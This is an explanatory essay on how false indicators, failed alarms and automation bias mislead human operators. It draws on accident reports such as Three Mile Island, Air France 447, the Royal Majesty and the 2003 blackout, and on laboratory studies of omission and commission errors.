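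A more recent sensor fault affected people monitoring their own blood glucose. *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, a notice from the US medical regulator, the FDA, confirms that some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors gave readings lower than the wearer's actual level. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* (2025) reports that the problem affected about 3 million sensors. Abbott had linked the fault to 736 serious injuries and seven deaths by 14 November 2025, according to the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*. By 7 January 2026, it had linked the fault to 860 injuries and seven deaths. Abbott reported these events as associated with the fault, which does not establish that the fault caused each one.

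A person with diabetes who believes a false low reading may eat extra carbohydrate or skip a dose of insulin. Either would raise a glucose level that is already higher than the display shows. The wearer could detect the error with the blood glucose meter built into the handheld reader, and the FDA advises people to use a meter when the readings don't match their symptoms or expectations. But the sensors are meant to replace blood tests in most treatment decisions. A wearer who feels well and finds the number plausible has no particular reason to test, unless she has heard of the recall and looked up her sensor's serial number.

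### A substitute position

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, according to a letter from the NTSB (1997), the US transport accident investigator, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. The ship drifted slowly west of its route for more than a day. It ran aground without injuries off Nantucket at 10:25 p.m. on 10 June, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

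The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes a radar screen that showed the officers a map of the planned route, with the ship within 200 metres of it. Each hour they marked the ship's position on a chart using data from the GPS receiver, and those positions were also on the route. They concluded that the ship was where it should be.

The receiver's own display did show the change. When the receiver lost the satellites, it gave a one-second series of chirps, and from then on the letters SOL and DR appeared on its screen, which was about three inches high. SOL meant no valid satellite position, and DR stood for dead reckoning. The officers knew what both meant, but they all testified that they had not seen them on this voyage. The receiver could also have set off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

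On the radar map, the substitute position looked exactly like a satellite position. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had designed it to identify itself to other equipment as a GPS source in both modes and to mark dead-reckoned data as invalid with a separate status code. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot and the radar map, expected a GPS receiver to send blank fields when it had no satellite position, and its autopilot did not check the status code. In another letter, the NTSB (1997) argued that the receiver should have identified itself as an integrated instrument and stated which mode it was in. According to the main report, however, the industry standard for such mode messages did not list dead reckoning as a mode.

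To guard against bad positions, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position was more than 200 metres away from it. This check was useful while the receiver had a satellite signal. After the cable came loose, the receiver also used dead reckoning, so the two positions agreed however far the ship drifted.

The officers' past experience may also have misled them. They had often seen the GPS become unreliable for a few minutes, which they called "chopping". When this happened, the map jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded. On this voyage the map was steady and the alarm was silent, so the officers may have assumed that the GPS signal was good, although the NTSB does not record that any of them reasoned this way.

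A lot of contrary evidence came from outside the display. At about 6:45 p.m., the chief officer saw a radar target near where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles west-southwest of the expected one. The ship had drifted far enough in roughly that direction to meet it at the expected time and bearing. Sun glare kept him from identifying the buoy by sight, but when the captain asked, he confirmed that they had passed the expected one. He did not mention that he had seen it only on radar.

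From about 8:30 p.m., lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. Radio towers on Nantucket carry red lights that ships in the traffic lanes normally can't see. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have missed it. Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The captain came to the bridge twice during that watch, and both times he was reassured by the map and the chart.

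The ship also carried Loran-C, which finds a ship's position using radio stations on land. The Loran-C showed the correct position after the grounding. The second officer treated it as a backup and did not use it to check the GPS. The chief officer testified that he did compare the two at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because the error had been growing since the previous afternoon. The depth alarm should have sounded as the ship crossed shallow water during the last hour, but investigators found it set to zero, its usual setting in port.

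The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, poor training, the design of the system, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. In Moses and Shamo's terms, the map was a false indicator, while the letters on the receiver were a true one that the officers did not take in. Their framework does not cover the error of failing to take in a true indicator.

An aircraft's satellite navigation receiver can work properly and still give a false position if the signals reaching it are counterfeit. In this kind of interference, called spoofing, a transmitter imitates the satellites' signals. The receiver calculates a position from them and may mark it as valid, even though the aircraft is somewhere else. In jamming, a transmitter drowns out the satellites' signals, and the receiver can flag that it has lost its position. Airline crews have encountered both in recent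 years, especially near war zones.

The Royal Majesty's receiver displayed letters indicating that it was using dead reckoning. An aircraft receiver that accepts counterfeit signals may display no such warning, so the crew has to compare its position with a source that doesn't depend on satellites, such as a ground beacon or a controller's radar. The aircraft's inertial system, which tracks its movements from on board, can provide another check, but some aircraft use satellite positions to correct the inertial one. A false satellite position can then affect both of the positions being compared, much as the ship's autopilot ended up comparing one dead-reckoned position with another.

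### One window for a rate and an angle

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 with 96 people on board was descending towards Strasbourg in cloud when it hit a mountain ridge. A French government commission reported on the crash in the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

The crew of an Airbus A320 meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which for this aircraft was about 800 feet per minute, but it descended at 3,300 feet per minute. Pilots could set a descent as an angle or as a vertical speed, and the autopilot panel displayed both in the same window. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and one of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The pilots most likely entered 33 for the angle while the panel was in vertical speed mode. They would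 then have seen the digits they expected and concluded that they had set the right descent.

The crew probably selected the wrong mode, but the FAA says that investigators did not conclusively establish this. RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* likewise reports that they reached no definitive account of the descent rate. The details also vary between sources. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* says the crew tried to enter "-3.3", and the same number meant 3,300 feet per minute in the other mode. In the FAA's version, the two settings differed by a decimal point.

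The decimal point distinguished the two settings, and the panel also showed the mode, whereas the lamp at Three Mile Island was dark whether the valve was shut or stuck. If the crew did make this mistake, they had the information they needed but read a correct indicator by the rule for the other mode. The number in the window showed only what the crew had asked for, so they had to check what the aircraft was doing on their altitude and vertical speed instruments.

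Those instruments were the main evidence against their belief. The aircraft hit the ridge at 2,620 feet. According to RVS, it should have been at about 4,300 feet there. At 3,300 feet per minute, the descent from 5,000 feet to the point of impact would take less than 45 seconds. The crew could not see the mountains, and the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system.

The crew's workload also peaked suddenly during those seconds, according to the findings in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The controller's directions had not lined the aircraft up with the approach in time, so the crew had to correct their course, prepare the aircraft for landing and begin the descent at the same time. The commission, whose list of causes is reproduced in FAA's *Accident causes* (2022), criticised them for omitting many required call-outs and the checks of height against distance that would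 have shown they were too low. It also criticised the display, which it considered suitable for normal situations but unable to adequately warn a crew facing a display error.

### A true reading and a false rule

At Three Mile Island, a second indicator misled the operators even though it was accurate. The pressuriser gauge correctly showed a rising water level, which the operators took to mean that the reactor's cooling system had too much water. They reduced the flow of water into the system from the emergency pumps and continued to drain some off, while the system was losing water through the stuck valve.

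The pressuriser level is a useful guide in normal operation, when the rest of the system is full of liquid water. But as the pressure fell, some of the water in the reactor boiled. The steam took up more room than the water had and pushed water into the pressuriser, towards the open valve at the top. BTW Media explains that the level was not a reliable measure of the water in the reactor once the system contained both water and steam. Training had also emphasised that operators must not let the pressuriser fill completely, because a full pressuriser has no steam cushion to absorb changes in pressure. A rising level therefore seemed to be a reason to add less water.

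A more accurate gauge would have shown the same rise. The operators needed either a different measurement or a rule for when to stop relying on this one. But with the valve lamp, a better rule could only have made them aware that they didn't know whether the valve had shut.

The two mistakes also supported each other. The operators believed the valve was shut, so they did not think water was escaping through it, and the rising level seemed to show that there was too much. Believing there was too much water made a leak seem unlikely, which gave them less reason to question the lamp. Each belief therefore gave them a reason to doubt an instrument that contradicted the other.

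Some investigations concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause of the accident, because the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The President's Commission agreed about the effect of the cooling but did not accept that operator error was the fundamental cause. It found that equipment failures had contributed to the operators' confusion and that deficient training had left them unprepared. The operators' handling of the pressuriser supports the Commission's view, since they were following what they had learned when they cut the flow of water.

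## How does an operator come to lack information, and when does the gap become a false belief?

At Three Mile Island, no instrument showed the operators the relief valve's position, and the lamp gave them a false belief about it. Without the lamp, they would only have lacked the information. Information can go missing in several ways, most of which merely leave the operator uninformed. The gap becomes a false belief when she expects to be told of any trouble and takes hearing nothing to mean that nothing is wrong.

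### How information goes missing

Many of the examples here come from the crash of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330. In its final report, France's air accident investigator, the BEA (2012), examines what the pilots could and could not learn from their displays.

Sometimes an operator lacks information because no instrument measures it. On flight 447, ice crystals collected inside the Pitot probes, the tubes whose pressure readings give the airspeed. Such crystals bounce off the outside of a probe without leaving visible ice, so a pilot can't see the blockage. The flight computers detected the blockage indirectly, from a sudden fall in several measured speeds.

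In other cases a sensor measures the quantity, but the display leaves it out. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The A330 measured this angle and used it to trigger the stall warning, but did not display it to the pilots. On flight 447, the computers also rejected the inconsistent speed readings without displaying a message about this, so the crew saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot.

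The Boeing 737 MAX had a similar gap. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, one of the two angle-of-attack sensors gave a false high value, and a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. Boeing had intended every MAX to alert the pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the software enabled the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which most did not have. So the pilots got no alert, even though the aircraft had both sensor values. Anyone who thought the alert was standard could also have taken its absence to mean that the sensors agreed.

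Information also goes missing when several states share one indication, as with the single landing-gear lamp. On the A330, the message "PROT LOST" appears whenever the flight controls switch from their normal mode to any of the modes called alternate law. The message suggests that all the automatic protections are gone, but one always remains in alternate law and others may remain in reduced form. The pilot's only explicit indication of which version of alternate law is active is a small red flag beside the speed scale.

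A display may show the right information at a moment when nobody can use it. On flight 447, fault messages replaced one another so quickly that they made the crew's analysis harder. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the main stall warning. The button that would have silenced it was unlit. One of the crew pressed the lit button next to it, which was for a different warning, perhaps hoping to stop the noise. To include such cases, Moses and Shamo's model would have to exclude from the operator's local state any message she had no chance to read or hear.

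Finally, an operator may notice an indication but not know how to interpret it. BEA found that the A330's documentation did not describe how the stall warning worked, such as the thresholds at which it sounded. The manual's description of the warning also did not clearly mention buffet, the shaking that accompanies a stall, which pilots often mistake for a sign of flying too fast.

The 737 MAX is again a parallel, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The pilots on the first flight could feel the nose drop and see the trim wheels turn, but they had no rule connecting either with a bad angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing had expected crews to use an existing procedure for unwanted movement of the horizontal tail, whatever the cause. It told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, but supplying the missing rule did not prevent a second crash four months later. A pilot who has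 learned such a rule still has to recognise when it applies and use it while dealing with other warnings.

### Silence as good news

None of these gaps has to produce a false belief. The driver whose car has no brake fluid lamp doesn't know the fluid level, and she is aware of that. To form a false belief, as the driver with the broken lamp did, she would have to assume something like "if there were trouble, I would have been told".

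This is often a good rule, and it is correct in Moses and Shamo's sense as long as an alarm covers every kind of trouble and always works. If the alarm fails, the rule becomes false but the operator notices no change, as with the brake lamp.

An operator who doesn't know that an alarm has failed can greatly underestimate the risk of trouble. Suppose there is trouble on one shift in a hundred, and a working alarm detects 99 per cent of it and never sounds falsely. If the alarm is working and the operator hears nothing, the chance of trouble is about one in 10,000. If the alarm has failed, the chance is still one in a hundred, because she would have heard nothing either way. If she assumes that the alarm is working, she therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of about a hundred.

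Operators in Ohio faced this danger on 14 August 2003, the day of a blackout that affected eight US states and Ontario. At about 14:14, the alarm system failed in the control room of the electricity company FirstEnergy. According to BTW Media's summary of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the grid was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05. For about 50 minutes, an operator who took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was within limits would have been right only by luck.

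At 15:05:41, one of the company's 345-kilovolt lines touched a tree and went out. Two more high-voltage lines went out in the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* says that the operators didn't know about any of the three losses because the alarm had failed, and that they "took no action" that might have contained the damage.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the North American electricity industry's reliability council, finds that the operators received no new alarms after 14:14 but did not begin to suspect the alarm system for more than 90 minutes. Their first suspicions therefore came after 15:44, at least 38 minutes after the first of the three lines went out.

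NERC blames the operators in part for not noticing the failure. A control room like this one ordinarily receives routine alarms throughout the day, so a long silence was evidence that something was wrong. But a silence is harder to notice than a lamp coming on, because it becomes suspicious only gradually and an operator has to remember how long it has lasted.

NERC points out that if the operators had known about the failure, they could have warned neighbouring companies and MISO, the regional coordinator, to watch FirstEnergy's lines more closely, although no procedure specifically required such a warning. The alarm failure was only part of the cause of the blackout. BTW Media also describes failures of planning, maintenance and coordination, and the regional collapse came only after another hour of line losses and falling voltage.

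A 2025 recall affected more than 700,000 of Dexcom's handheld receivers (MedTech Dive, 2025), which display a diabetic person's glucose level and sound an alert when it is too high or too low. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* (2025) confirms that a speaker problem in some of them could prevent the alert from sounding, and lists at least 56 reported injuries and no deaths. The agency's recall record (FDA, 2025) attributes the problem to defective foam or an assembly error, either of which could disconnect the speaker from the circuit board.

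The Abbott sensors in the earlier recall gave false numbers, whereas the Dexcom fault affected only the sound. A wearer who looked at the Dexcom screen could still learn that her glucose was low. But an alert is meant to spare her from having to keep looking, and she can't look while she is asleep. When the receiver fails to sound, she has a false reason to leave it alone.

Dexcom told users to test the speaker every time they charged the receiver, but cautioned that a speaker that beeps during the test may still fail later without warning. A successful test therefore shows only that the speaker worked at that moment, and the wearer has to assume that it will still work overnight.

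### The stall warning on flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes, and at 2:10:05 a.m. the autopilot disconnected. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the stall warning sounded briefly twice. One co-pilot took over the flying and raised the nose.

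Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds", so the crew knew they were missing at least some information. Neither co-pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, and BEA suggests that they did not connect it with what they were seeing. They had practised it in a simulator a few months earlier, but without any fault messages. This time there were many messages, and none of them identified the problem.

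The gap was short. The left display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right display for at most 61. The second co-pilot may have prolonged the error on the right display by switching it to another source just as the original source was about to recover. Meanwhile, the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed, although the second co-pilot asked his colleague several times to descend.

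At 2:10:51, the stall warning began again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose, although he needed to lower it. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning. The captain returned at about 2:11:42, and the warning stopped within seconds. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees.

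The stall warning stopped because Airbus had designed it to stop when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. The warning sounds when the highest valid angle of attack exceeds a threshold, and the angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to give a valid value. Below 60 knots, the system therefore treats the angles as invalid and gives no warning, to prevent false alarms. In normal law, the flight computers keep the angle of attack below the point of stall however hard the pilot pulls. But the aircraft was in alternate law after the measured speeds disagreed, and in that law it can stall and the pilots depend on the warning.

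| Angle of attack | Measured speeds | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Normal | Silent |
| Above the threshold | At least one is 60 knots or more | Sounds |
| Far above the threshold, as on flight 447 | All below 60 knots | Silent |

Silence from the stall warning could therefore mean that the wing was flying normally or that the stall was extremely deep. The pilots had other evidence, including an altimeter that showed them falling, but no other display was specific to a stall. A marker on the speed scale normally shows the speed at which the warning will sound, but it disappears when the computers reject the measured speeds.

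The design also reversed what it usually means when a warning starts or stops. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the airflow improved, the measured angles became valid again and the warning sounded, but it stopped when he raised the nose. BEA found that he appears to have reacted to the renewed warning at least twice by raising the nose. A pilot who judged his actions by whether they silenced the warning would have learned the opposite of what he needed to do. BEA does not say that he reasoned this way, and it considers that by this stage it was probably too late to recover control.

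The more important question is why he didn't respond during the first 54 seconds, when the warning was sounding correctly. BEA offers several possibilities. Noise in the cockpit may have kept him from recognising the warning. He may have heard it and thought it was false, as other crews had done in similar incidents. The first two warnings had been very short, partly because the false low speeds cut them off, which may have made the later one less credible.

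He may also have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. The shaking and the noise of the air could have suggested this, and an arrow on his speed display indicated acceleration. Later he said "I have the impression we have speed" and reduced the thrust to idle, which fits that belief. Or he may not have fully registered the change to alternate law, and so could have thought a stall was impossible.

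The flight director, a pair of crossbars that show the pilot how to steer, may also have encouraged him to keep the nose up. The bars disappear when the system lacks valid data and come back when the data seem valid again. BEA thinks this makes the bars more credible when they return, since a pilot can take their presence to mean that their guidance is good. They came back four seconds before the long stall warning, set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and indicated that he should raise the nose slightly.

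### From an unsafe action to a missing fact

BEA treats the pilot's state of mind as a set of possibilities. Ahrenbach tries to derive part of it with Dynamic Agent Safety Logic, the logic behind the two safety properties described earlier. For a hard nose-up input, Ahrenbach's safety condition is that the aircraft is in normal law and all three speed displays show cruising speed. If this condition is *s*, the derivation has three steps:

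1. The pilot makes the input. By axiom, a pilot acts only if he believes that the action is safe, so he believes *s*.
2. But *s* is false, because the aircraft is in alternate law and two of the displays show a very low speed. Nobody can know something false, so he does not know *s*.
3. His belief in *s* is therefore false. Like the trusting pilot who was wrong about her landing gear, he cannot recognise that he doesn't know it.

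Ahrenbach checked the result with Coq, a program that verifies proofs. He also proved more generally that whenever a pilot takes an action whose safety condition is false, the pilot is unaware that he does not know the condition to be true. If the axioms hold, an observer can therefore identify what a pilot is missing without asking him.

The flight recorder on flight 447 did not store the speed on the right display. Ahrenbach assumes that this speed stayed correct, but BEA concluded that it was wrong for up to 61 seconds. This does not affect the proof, because the aircraft was in alternate law and *s* was false in either case.

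The content of *s* is a more serious problem. If the pilot believed the whole condition, he believed that all three displays showed cruising speed. Yet he said "we haven't got a good display of speed", and he was still raising the nose when the long stall warning sounded. Applying the logic to those later inputs implies that he held a belief that contradicts his own words. Either the condition should include less, or he sometimes acted without believing that the action was safe, as a startled pilot might.

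The modeller's choice of safety condition also determines which false belief can be derived. Ahrenbach applies the same argument to Asiana flight 214, which hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in 2013. In this case, the safety condition for reducing thrust is that the autothrottle is on. It was off, so it follows in the logic that the captain believed it was on. This may be true, but it follows only because the modeller included the autothrottle in the condition.

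Ahrenbach wants to use the logic in a cockpit monitor that would respond to an unsafe input by dimming less important information until the pilot corrected the input. The monitor would need data on the true state of the aircraft, and some of that data was missing on flight 447 because the computers had rejected the airspeed readings. It could still have drawn attention to the change of control law, since the computers had made that change.

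### Many explanations for the same actions

In *Catching cognitive biases in an erroneous decision making process*, Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues also work backwards from the pilot's actions, but they look for every state of mind that could explain those actions. They use belief revision, the study of how someone should give up beliefs that conflict with new information.

Suppose a man believes that it is raining, that it is cold, and that rain and cold together bring snow. He looks outside and sees no snow. He can become consistent again by giving up any one of these three beliefs or by rejecting what he saw, so giving up two would be excessive. A set of beliefs is a minimal correction if removing it restores consistency and putting back any member would bring back the contradiction.

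Fouillard and colleagues simplify flight 447 to four moments. The pilot first notices shaking, the stall alarm and a sign of acceleration, and pulls the stick back. The alarm and the shaking stop, the aircraft falls faster, and he pulls again. He then pushes the stick forward. The alarm returns, and he pulls once more. They give him seven rules, such as "the stall alarm means a stall" and "pushing the stick ends a stall". At each moment, a program finds every minimal correction that would make his beliefs fit what he observed and did.

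The program found 903 sequences of corrections. Some cover all the factors that the researchers took from BEA's report, some differ from the report but could still explain the crash, and some are absurd. Four of them start like this:

| What the pilot disregards at the first moment | His state of mind |
|---|---|
| The alarm, and the rule that shaking means a stall | He thinks the aircraft is flying too fast |
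| The shaking, and the rule that the alarm means a stall | He thinks the aircraft is flying too fast, and by the end he has no idea what to do |
| The sign of acceleration, and the rule that pushing ends a stall | He recognises the stall but does not know how to end it |
| All three rules that would identify a stall or excessive speed | He has no view, and his first action is random |

Fouillard and colleagues reject the last as impossible for a professional pilot. The other three fit the same stick movements but differ in ways that matter for the distinction between unsound and inadequate knowledge. A pilot who thinks he is flying too fast has a false belief about the aircraft, while one who recognises the stall but has forgotten the remedy is right about the aircraft and lacks a rule for responding to it.

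To choose among the sequences, the researchers look for patterns that resemble known cognitive biases, such as a preference for information that confirms an existing belief. They matched the patterns to the sequences by hand, and they admit that closely related biases are hard to tell apart. They had not yet asked aviation experts to check the results. The number 903 depends on which rules and observations they put in, so it does not measure how uncertain anyone should be about this pilot.

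None of the seven rules allows the pilot to conclude anything from the alarm's silence, so the model can't represent a pilot who pulled the stick, heard the alarm stop and concluded that pulling had worked. Adding a rule that silence means no stall would make that reasoning possible and change the number of explanations.

### What investigators can establish afterwards

Investigators can often reconstruct what the displays showed, though the record may be incomplete. BEA, for example, could give only an upper limit for how long the right-hand speed was wrong. But it could determine from the design that the stall warning stops when all the measured speeds drop below 60 knots. The warning therefore cannot meet the detection condition by itself, whatever any pilot believed.

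Finding out what the operators concluded is harder. Their words help but can be ambiguous. BEA notes that when the co-pilot said "We've lost the speeds", he could have meant the airspeed itself or the markers for the limit speeds beside it. Survivors can explain what they meant, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did, though some of the officers' testimony was hard to believe.

What operators leave unsaid is even weaker evidence. The crew of flight 447 never mentioned the stall warning, but they may still have noticed it. Concluding from their silence that they did not would repeat an inference that operators can be led to make from silence in a control room. It would be reliable only if pilots always announced the warnings they heard, and BEA found no standard call-out in the documentation for the actions that a stall warning requires.

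An operator's actions can help narrow down what they believed only if we make assumptions about how people reason, such as the axiom that pilots act only when they believe an action is safe. The Ohio operators' failure to respond to the lost lines is also ambiguous, because they would have done nothing whether they were sure that all was well or had not thought about the lines at all.

Comparing crews can avoid part of this problem. The BEA studied earlier incidents in which pilots lost their speed displays in cruise, and found that those crews had also tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false. It concluded that another crew could well fail to react to the first warning, as this one did. That is a reason to change the warning or the training, even if nobody can establish whether the pilot flying heard the warning or what he believed about it.

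## How do people act on false information and on missing information?

Accident investigators have to infer what a crew noticed and believed, but laboratory researchers can withhold a warning or give a false one and count how many people make a mistake.

### Prompts that never came and prompts that were false

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues ran experiments of this kind in the 1990s and divided the mistakes into two types. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

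Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a false instruction at six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always right.

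| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 false instructions | 3.9 followed | None given |
| All 100 events | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed about 3 per cent of the same events. The gauges and map showed both groups the same information, so the aid must have changed how closely the students watched them.

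The aid still improved the students' total score. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) seems to describe the same experiment, and summarises it as showing that people without automation outperformed people with a very reliable but imperfect aid. In the figures reported to NASA, that was true only when the aid failed. The students were better off with the aid if every event matters equally, but in a cockpit the few events that an aid misses may matter most.

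The students' estimates suggest they did not believe that silence meant all was well. On average they thought the aid announced only 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Someone who thinks that a fifth of events go unannounced can't consistently treat silence as proof that nothing has happened. The students gave these estimates at the end, though, so they may have trusted the aid more earlier on. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both types. A student could have handed the job of watching the gauges to the aid without forming any belief about what the gauges showed.

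Students who made commission errors by following a false instruction may have checked the gauges and trusted the computer over them, or they may never have checked. To test this, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which they are flying an aircraft, hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which gave different reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. Their average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), and most students followed the more reliable source.

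Skitka concludes that people make commission errors because they don't check. The scenario supports this only indirectly, since it showed the students both readings and gave them no other work. But it is evidence against the idea that people generally trust a computer over a gauge. If Skitka is right, many of the students who followed false instructions had a false belief they would have corrected by looking at a gauge.

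### A second pair of eyes

In another experiment in the NASA report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with a similar aid. They made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Working in pairs made no difference to either type of error.

Students who had the two types of error explained to them beforehand made fewer commission errors than students with ordinary training (2.59 compared with 3.84), but just as many omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the abstract of their published crew study. A possible reason is that a student who has learned to distrust the aid can check the gauge whenever an instruction appears, but has no such prompt when the aid misses an event.

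The second person's failure to help is more surprising, since two people ought to notice more than one. Eye-tracking of airline crews suggests that both pilots may look at the same instruments and so miss the same information. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, found that when flying pilots looked less at the main flight instrument and more at the navigation display, monitoring pilots did the same. The flying pilots' average time on the main instrument fell from 212.8 to 47.8 seconds, and the monitoring pilots' fell from 58.5 to 39.8. Jarvis suggests that some accidents blamed on insufficient monitoring may instead involve two pilots watching the same things.

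### Evidence that nobody had shown

Professional pilots made these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits in simulated flights where both types of error were possible. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other evidence and less likely to make errors.

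When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" evidence they would have expected to see but which had not been there. For example, a pilot who follows a false fire warning might later recall other signs of a fire.

This finding has two possible explanations. A pilot may have believed at the time that she had seen the evidence, in which case one false indicator led her to several false beliefs. Or she may have acted on the warning alone and filled in the rest later, when someone asked her to justify her action. We can't tell which from the finding, but either way it makes testimony weaker evidence of what an operator knew. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty described comparing two position readings that should have been much further apart than he said, but he may have been sincere.

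### When an alarm sounds and when it is silent

An engineer who sets an alarm's threshold has to trade false alarms against missed problems. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer problems but sounds more often when nothing is wrong.

Joachim Meyer, a researcher on warnings, proposed that people respond to alarm systems in two separate ways. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. A sensible operator's compliance should depend on how often an alarm means real trouble, and her reliance should depend on how often silence means there is none. False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and missed events should reduce only reliance.

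Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students in four groups. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge went outside its permitted range. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in 40 of them. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 cases but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm missed 32 of the 40 cases and gave no false alarms. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

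| Alarm | Correct when it sounds | Correct when silent | Average response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 0.37 s |

On the comparable trials, students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds to respond to a failure.

The students whose alarm was prone to misses behaved as the theory predicts. When the alarm did sound, they responded as quickly as the group with the perfect alarm. They were worse at tracking the target, apparently because they were also watching the gauge.

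The students with the false alarms responded more slowly even to true alarms, and they seem to have checked the gauge first. This is the lower compliance that Meyer's theory predicts. But their tracking also suffered, even before an alarm sounded and on trials without one. They had no reason to look at the gauge when their alarm was silent, because silence was always correct. False alarms seemed to reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

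Dixon and colleagues suggest several explanations. People notice a false alarm as soon as they check it, but they may not notice a missed event until much later, if at all. A person who keeps catching false alarms may decide that the alarm is generally unreliable and also stop trusting it when it is silent. The repeated sounds may also have distracted the students from tracking.

Another possibility is that the students were looking at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm quickly. The researchers doubt this, because these students were slow to respond. But the alarm sounded in 72 of each student's 80 trials, so it would have been reasonable to prepare for it. The group had only eight students, and each had only eight trials without an alarm.

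An earlier experiment gives some support to the overall result. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying simulated drones with the same four arrangements. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention to the instruments the alarm monitored and away from their other tasks, though that experiment was also too small for firm conclusions.

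Dixon's students whose alarm missed most failures caught about 95 per cent of the ones it missed. Skitka's students caught only about 59 per cent of the events that their aid failed to announce. The tasks were different, so this comparison is rough. Dixon's students knew that silence meant little and were often reminded of it, whereas Skitka's aid missed only six events in more than an hour of flying. An operator may stay well aware of what she doesn't know if her alarm usually fails, but learn to assume that silence means all is well if it rarely does.

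### Why the pairs do not match

Omission errors do not correspond to inadequate knowledge, or commission errors to unsound knowledge, because an operator's knowledge depends on how she interprets the alarm as well as on what the alarm does.

| What happens | If she trusts the alarm | If she knows it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| There is trouble, but the alarm is silent | She believes that all is well, so her knowledge is both unsound and inadequate | She doesn't know whether there is trouble; her knowledge is inadequate unless she checks |
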